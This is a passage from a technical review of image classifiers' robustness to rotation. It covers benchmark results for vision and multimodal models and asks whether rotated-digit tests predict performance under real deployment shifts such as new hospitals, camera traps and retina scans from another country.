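| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

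The figures somewhat understate the vision networks' accuracy because Ollikka and colleagues used the larger Noisy Student network to help choose the poses. It had misclassified 45 of the 96, and they offered its wrong answer as the alternative. The five other networks scored 80.0% on the poses it had classified correctly and 54.2% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the test had used that proportion of failures, the five networks' average would be about 76%, still far below the human score.

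GPT-4o's score on the 96 pictures has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its lead over SigLIP could be due to chance. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o is too large to be chance. Claude 3 Opus did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because any answer other than one of the two names counted as wrong.

People needed time to do well. They took two seconds on average when there was no limit. With a limit of 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks, though they got different pictures wrong. Earlier psychology experiments found that people take longer to name an object the further it is from upright. An ordinary vision network does the same amount of computation for every picture. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the extra time allows further rounds of processing in the brain, and that networks might benefit from something similar.

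The researchers offer several explanations for Gemini's score. A vision-language model can use both names when it processes the picture, as a person can. But GPT-4o was given the same two names and scored 13 points lower, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gemini may also have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on these particular objects, because the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to show whether it did.

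### Tests of multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Most newer tests measure other abilities involving rotation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a photograph had been turned anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The table gives percentage accuracy on 50 photographs, using prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
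| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

GPT-5's accuracies at 90° and 270° add up to 100%, o3's to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 90%. A model that always detected that a photograph was sideways, but could not tell which way it was turned, would have a total of about 100% however it chose between the two directions. All three models may therefore recognise sideways photographs quite well and fail only to identify the direction. Insensitivity to mirroring, as in Maheshwari's ResNet-50, would produce this confusion, although Niu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

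A perfectly rotation-invariant classifier would score no better than 25% on average here, so a low score doesn't mean that a model fails to recognise what is in the photograph.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) came closer to testing recognition. It gave nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families multiple-choice questions about pictures. When the pictures were unchanged, the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. On average, flipping the pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of 42 other distortions did at their highest strength, including heavy noise. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on pictures being upright. Some of the loss may instead occur because a flip makes text hard to read and can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

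Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether a model can predict what a picture would show after a half-turn. They used 342 pairs of short strings made of characters that remain readable upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Six of nine open models read over 93% of the strings correctly in either orientation. None of the nine got more than 6.1% right when shown only the original picture and asked what the string would be after the half-turn.

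Reading the turned strings doesn't test robustness, since after the half-turn they consist of ordinary upright characters. The models' failure to predict the strings suggests they can't reliably rotate a picture in their reasoning, as a person might to identify an upside-down object. But the models did badly even when Wang and colleagues typed the strings as text, so the difficulty isn't only visual. A network could also recognise rotated objects without being able to describe the result of a rotation.

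### Extrapolation or a wider training range

Training at larger scale and on broader data has narrowed the gap between people and machines but has not reliably closed it. Gemini 1.5 matched people on one small test in 2024, but the open models that Saxena and colleagues tested in 2026 still lost accuracy on upside-down pictures.

Where the training data are at least partly known, the gains seem to come from training on a wider range of orientations. Noisy Student was most robust to the kind of rotation that its training included, and SWAG did not outperform it despite training on billions more photographs. Larger collections of photographs also contain more objects in odd positions, because people photograph overturned cars and chairs stacked on tables. Accuracy on ObjectPose was still lowest at 90°. If a network had learned a general rule about rotation, its accuracy should have varied less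 with angle, except where the view hid too much of the object.

Fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. The 2026 thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* claims that further training on rotated images fully corrects Gemma-3's unstable descriptions of them. Even if that is true, the extra training put those rotations inside the training range.

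For Gemini and other closed models, the question remains open because outsiders don't know which poses the training data contain. Testing them on newly made objects that have never been online would rule out memorised pictures, but the models could still have seen similar objects in the same poses. A stronger test would repeat Perin and Deny's digit experiment with photographs. Researchers would remove every upside-down picture of certain kinds of object from a large training set, keep the upside-down pictures of everything else, and test whether the trained model recognises the first group upside down.

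## What a rotation test says about shifts in deployment

Rotated digits often stand in for the changes that a system meets after installation, as they did in Sugiura and Matsutani's tests for small devices. Reasoning from the digits to such systems requires four premises:

1. Rotation itself causes the loss of accuracy on rotated digits.
2. The changes that deployed systems meet resemble rotation in the respects that matter.
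3. Classifiers that cope better with rotation also cope better with those changes.
4. Methods that raise accuracy on rotated digits raise it in deployment too.

The earlier comparisons of blur, cropping and ambiguous labels support the claim that rotation itself causes the loss of accuracy. The rest of the argument needs evidence from other kinds of data.

### How deployment shifts differ from rotation

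Rotating a digit by 30° changes only its orientation, by a known amount, and rotating it back undoes the change. Two rotations combine into one, and their angles add. Equivariant networks and canonicalisers both depend on this structure. Rotation doesn't change how often each digit appears or, except for some 6s and 9s, the labels.

A change of hospital alters images in a less orderly way than rotation does. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets whose shifts arose from how people collected the data. One has 455,954 tissue patches for detecting tumours, taken from five hospitals with different staining and imaging methods. Another has 203,029 photographs for identifying animals, taken by 323 camera traps that differ in angle, lighting and background. Classifiers are trained on images from some hospitals or cameras and tested on images from others. Models trained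 in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the shifted test data in all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap.

Koh and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d\, P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of data from one source, such as a hospital, and $q_d$ is that source's share. The test data come either from new sources or from the same sources in different proportions. Rotated digits fit this description if each angle counts as a source. But angles have an order and a distance between them, while the numbers assigned to hospitals are only names.

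Theory does offer general measures of distance. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, discuss guarantees of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $D$ is the training distribution, $D'$ is the shifted one and $d$ is a distance such as total variation. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Interpolation softens the strokes of a rotated digit, so an ideal detector could probably tell nearly every digit at 15° from an upright one. The distance would then be close to 1 at 15° and at 75° alike, and a bound of 1 allows any accuracy at all. Yet Daxberger and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 read nearly every digit correctly at 15° and only about a fifth at 75°. Degrees are far more informative here than total variation, and researchers have no agreed equivalent of degrees for hospitals.

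Deployment can also change how common each class is, or what a label means. A clinic for patients with advanced disease has a higher proportion of positive cases than a screening programme, and two clinics may set different thresholds between mild and moderate disease. Rotating a test set produces neither kind of change.

Natural shifts are not always harmful, however. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. They describe five others whose shifts did not, including street scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can greatly reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

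### Whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluates 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. It calls a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if all the images are unmodified. Every rotated-digit test is synthetic by this definition. The paper's seven natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected with ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

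As in Abe and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard network's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

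where $\text{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy. If standard networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 70% on the shifted images, a network that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to mislead a network, was −0.05. Neither group of synthetic changes isolates rotation, so these results apply to rotated digits only by analogy.

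The larger Noisy Student network was very robust to whole-image rotation in Abbas and Deny's tests, but it had only a small advantage on the newly collected photographs in ImageNetV2. Its accuracy there dropped by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its ordinary accuracy. That advantage could equally be due to its 300 million extra training images.

Robustness to changes in brightness and to Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with robustness to new datasets than robustness to some other synthetic changes did, but training networks on brighter or blurred images did not make them substantially more robust on those datasets. The one clear success was on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. There, a combination of two augmentation methods based on synthetic changes gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

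Effective robustness can also be a misleading goal. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that scores each network on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. They did better than predicted from their accuracy on ordinary frames, but that accuracy was already lower than the ordinary networks'.

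Training on more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, though not reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while another trained on 300 million photographs had −0.23.

### Predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy

Miller and colleagues tested how closely accuracy on shifted data follows ordinary accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and measured both accuracies for each. They transformed the accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and then plotted one against the other. On many shifts, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line.

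| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
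| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For tissue slides, accuracy at familiar hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one.

A simple model shows how a line can arise. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose images scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, so its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. The new accuracy is

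$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right).$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to 0 and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D).$$

With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 95% on ordinary images scores about 87.5% on shifted ones, and one that scores 80% falls to about 72%.

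The derivation assumes that the classifier's weights do not depend on the direction of the shift. Networks designed for rotation break that assumption, because their designers knew what the test would change. ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than Karella and colleagues' network on upright digits, but it misreads most digits at 120°, while rotation hardly affects the other network. Upright accuracy alone therefore does not predict which of the two can read rotated digits. Miller and colleagues cite Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed MNIST test set as another example of a linear trend, so accuracy on the same digits can follow the line under a natural shift and depart from it under rotation.

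Orientation may also help explain the camera-trap results, where networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied photographs make a network less sensitive to viewpoint, which would help with a camera mounted at a new angle. Pretraining did not change the line for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

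### Shortcuts, mislabelled images and averages

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and so labels any animal on grass a cow. Such a classifier should do well on photographs like those it was trained on and badly on photographs of cows in other settings.

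On many popular benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the best results under shift, and models that are more accurate on ordinary test data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), argue that this happens because the shortcuts in these benchmarks don't change in ways that harm accuracy, although the benchmarks are meant to test for such changes. If so, a high score would be weak evidence that a system will work after deployment when its training data contain a misleading shortcut.

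In RotatedMNIST, every digit class appears at every angle in similar proportions, so a classifier can't learn to predict the digit from the angle and then fail when that relationship changes. A method that looks for unstable shortcuts has nothing to remove, which may be one reason the methods on Ramé and colleagues' list all scored within a point of each other. Training on upright digits and testing on rotated ones is harder, but it still tests whether a classifier can recognize rotated digits without training on them, not whether it has learned a shortcut.

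Mislabelled training data can reverse the usual relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make shifted accuracy fall as ordinary accuracy rises. They also prove a lower limit on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. MNIST's labels are mostly reliable, so a rotation test on MNIST would not reveal this danger in a system trained on hastily labelled records.

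A good average can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches a shifted test set for groups of related images on which the usual relation breaks down, and reports such groups in widely used benchmarks. An average over the full circle likewise hides the worst angles. An experimenter can find those by sorting the digits by angle, but someone with photographs from a new hospital may not know which groups to look for.

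### One method on coloured digits and camera-trap photographs

If toy tests predict real performance, methods should rank similarly on both. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on altered digits, on four DomainBed datasets that mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and on camera-trap photographs. Its method, MESSI, uses several small networks called experts and a router that weights them for each image. Training makes the experts' features similar across selected data sources. CORAL, an older method, makes features similar across all sources, while GMoE and OMoE also use experts.

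| Method | Altered digits, best accuracy (%) | DomainBed average (%) | New camera traps, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSI | 75.3 | 66.2 | 33.2 |
| GMoE | – | 64.2 | 26.7 |
| OMoE | – | 63.1 | 28.0 |
| CORAL | 72.0 | 58.1 | – |

Macro F1 combines how many animals of a species the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, then averages over all species.

MESSI comes first in every column, but this is weak evidence that the digit ranking carries over, because only MESSI appears in all three. CORAL is the only other method in the digit test, and its DomainBed result comes from an older convolutional network, while the other three methods used a transformer. Ordinary training scored 59.8% with the older network and 61.9% with the transformer. GMoE leads OMoE by 1.1 points on DomainBed but trails it by 1.3 on the new camera traps. The camera-trap scores have no error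 margins, so this reversal may be due to chance.

The digit test also has a low ceiling. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. If a classifier identifies the true group with probability $a$, it agrees with the noisy label with probability

$$0.75a + 0.25(1 - a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.$$

A perfect classifier would therefore score 75% on average. MESSI's 75.3% matches that maximum within sampling error, and CORAL's 72.0% corresponds to identifying about 94% of the true groups correctly. With 17 training sources, the most that Nguyen and colleagues tried, MESSI scored 73.5% (about 97% of the true groups) and CORAL 69.4% (about 89%).

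Each training source in this test has an angle, in steps of 45°, and a colour that is related to the label to some degree. The final test uses upright digits whose colour is unrelated to the label. Some training sources can be upright too, so this is also not a test of out-of-range angles. The main difficulty is ignoring the colour. With only three training sources, both methods scored about 51%, roughly what guessing would give.

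On the camera-trap photographs, MESSI leads OMoE by 5.2 points on new cameras and by 3.9 points on new photographs from familiar cameras, where there is no shift. By Taori and colleagues' reasoning, much of MESSI's advantage may come from being a better classifier in general rather than a more robust one.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the ranking of methods on toy benchmarks to change on other datasets. A simple shortcut that varies strongly between sources, such as colour in ColoredMNIST, favours methods that compare statistics across sources or groups. The subtler and more complex shifts in DomainBed can weaken the conditions those methods need. Even on ColoredMNIST, the benefit was smaller with more training data. With 500 training images, a method that suppresses colour scored 74.5% and ordinary training scored 69.0%. With 2,000 images,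 the scores were 91.5% and 90.0%.

### Eye scans from another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, studied a medical system that passes uncertain cases to a specialist. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 American retina scans to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. They then tested the networks on 42,670 other American scans and on 2,929 scans from India, where the patients and equipment were different and the images noisier.

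The class frequencies changed too. About 19% of the American test scans showed sight-threatening disease, compared with about 41% of the Indian dataset. That difference alone can change accuracy. A network that detects 60% of diseased eyes and correctly clears 95% of the others in both countries would have an accuracy of 88% with the American frequencies and 81% with the Indian ones.

The benchmark therefore also uses the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The proportion of diseased eyes does not directly affect it. The table shows results for an ordinary network and for one with variational inference, the method that had the best Brier score on heavily rotated digits in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment. The last column covers only the 30% of scans for which each network's predictions had the lowest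 uncertainty, with a specialist handling the rest.

| Network and test scans | AUC, all scans (%) | Accuracy, all scans (%) | AUC, most certain 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, American | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| Ordinary, Indian | 92.2 | 86.2 | 55.4 |
| Variational inference, American | 83.3 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
| Variational inference, Indian | 91.4 | 84.1 | 93.0 |

The ordinary network had a higher AUC in India than in America, which might persuade a hospital to adopt it. But its confidence in India was a poor indicator of whether it was right. On the 30% of Indian scans where it was most confident, its AUC was little better than guessing and its accuracy was 85.4%. It got nearly 130 of these roughly 880 scans wrong, and a specialist would see none of those errors. Band and colleagues found that class proportions do not explain the higher AUC in India and suggest that the patients or cameras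 may be responsible.

Variational inference does worse here than the ordinary network on familiar data but is more trustworthy on shifted data, as it was with rotated digits. This is some evidence that a toy result can carry over to a medical setting, but the pattern does not hold for every shift. In another test, the networks trained on scans with at most moderate disease and then had to recognise severe cases. The ordinary network's confidence was more reliable in that test than that of most variational methods.

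The severity test also shows that data outside the training range can be easier to classify. The networks' AUC rose on severe cases, probably because severe disease often has the same signs as moderate disease, only stronger. Rotating a digit further from upright, by contrast, does not make its strokes clearer.

### What failing and passing a rotation test can show

Controlled shifts are still useful because they isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. A drop between 30° and 60° is due to the angle, whereas a drop between two hospitals could be due to the stain, the scanner, the patients or all three. Experimenters can also repeat the rotation test easily on any network, with thousands of labelled digits at each angle. A new hospital supplies only one example of a shift, and specialists have to label its images.

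A synthetic change can also be close enough to a real one to be useful. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on real blurry photographs. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying synthetic shifts, since attackers can use adversarial changes in practice. Similarly, rotated digits directly test a machine that reads crooked forms.

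A failed rotation test is a counterexample to any claim that a classifier handles new conditions in general. The plain ResNet-18 misread most digits at 75° with high confidence, so a standard classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate when an input is unfamiliar. But failing the test doesn't show that a particular system is unsafe, because a classifier that misreads upside-down digits may work well in a machine that only receives upright ones.

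Passing a rotation test is weaker evidence than failing one. A pass supports only a claim about rotation, and a designer can achieve it by building in rotation symmetry, which does not help the model handle a faded stain. For models trained on huge collections of web images, a pass may not even show that the model can handle unfamiliar angles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that such collections cover so many kinds of image that they may include the conditions a test treats as new.

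### A rotation test for tissue slides

Tissue can lie at any angle on a microscope slide, and the angle doesn't affect whether it contains a tumour. The training range is therefore already close to the full circle, as in mnist-rot, and there may be no out-of-range angle to test. The important test is whether the classifier gives the same answer for the same tissue at every angle, and whether it still does so at a new hospital.

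The results from the five hospitals in WILDS show why the test has to include a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that accuracies at the new hospital still varied widely after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong augmentation reduced but did not eliminate this variation, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy there easier to predict. These figures combine the effects of stain, scanner and all other differences between hospitals, so they do not show how much orientation contributes.

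A useful rotation test would turn each tissue patch by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, because quarter-turns need no interpolation and keep all the tissue in the frame. At other angles the corners leave the frame, so the missing tissue, rather than the angle, could change the network's answer. To test those angles, the experimenter should cut circular patches from the original slide. The test should also cover several training runs of each network and hold out each hospital in turn.

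Such a test could reveal errors before anyone at the new hospital has labelled a slide. If a network classifies a patch as healthy at one angle and cancerous at another, at least one of its four answers is wrong. If this happens for a fraction $q$ of the patches, the average error over the four orientations is at least $q/4$. With disagreement on 20% of patches, for example, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because an unfamiliar stain can produce the same wrong answer at all four angles. A network with exact quarter-turn symmetry would always give the same answer at all four angles, even if its accuracy at the new hospital were no better than guessing.
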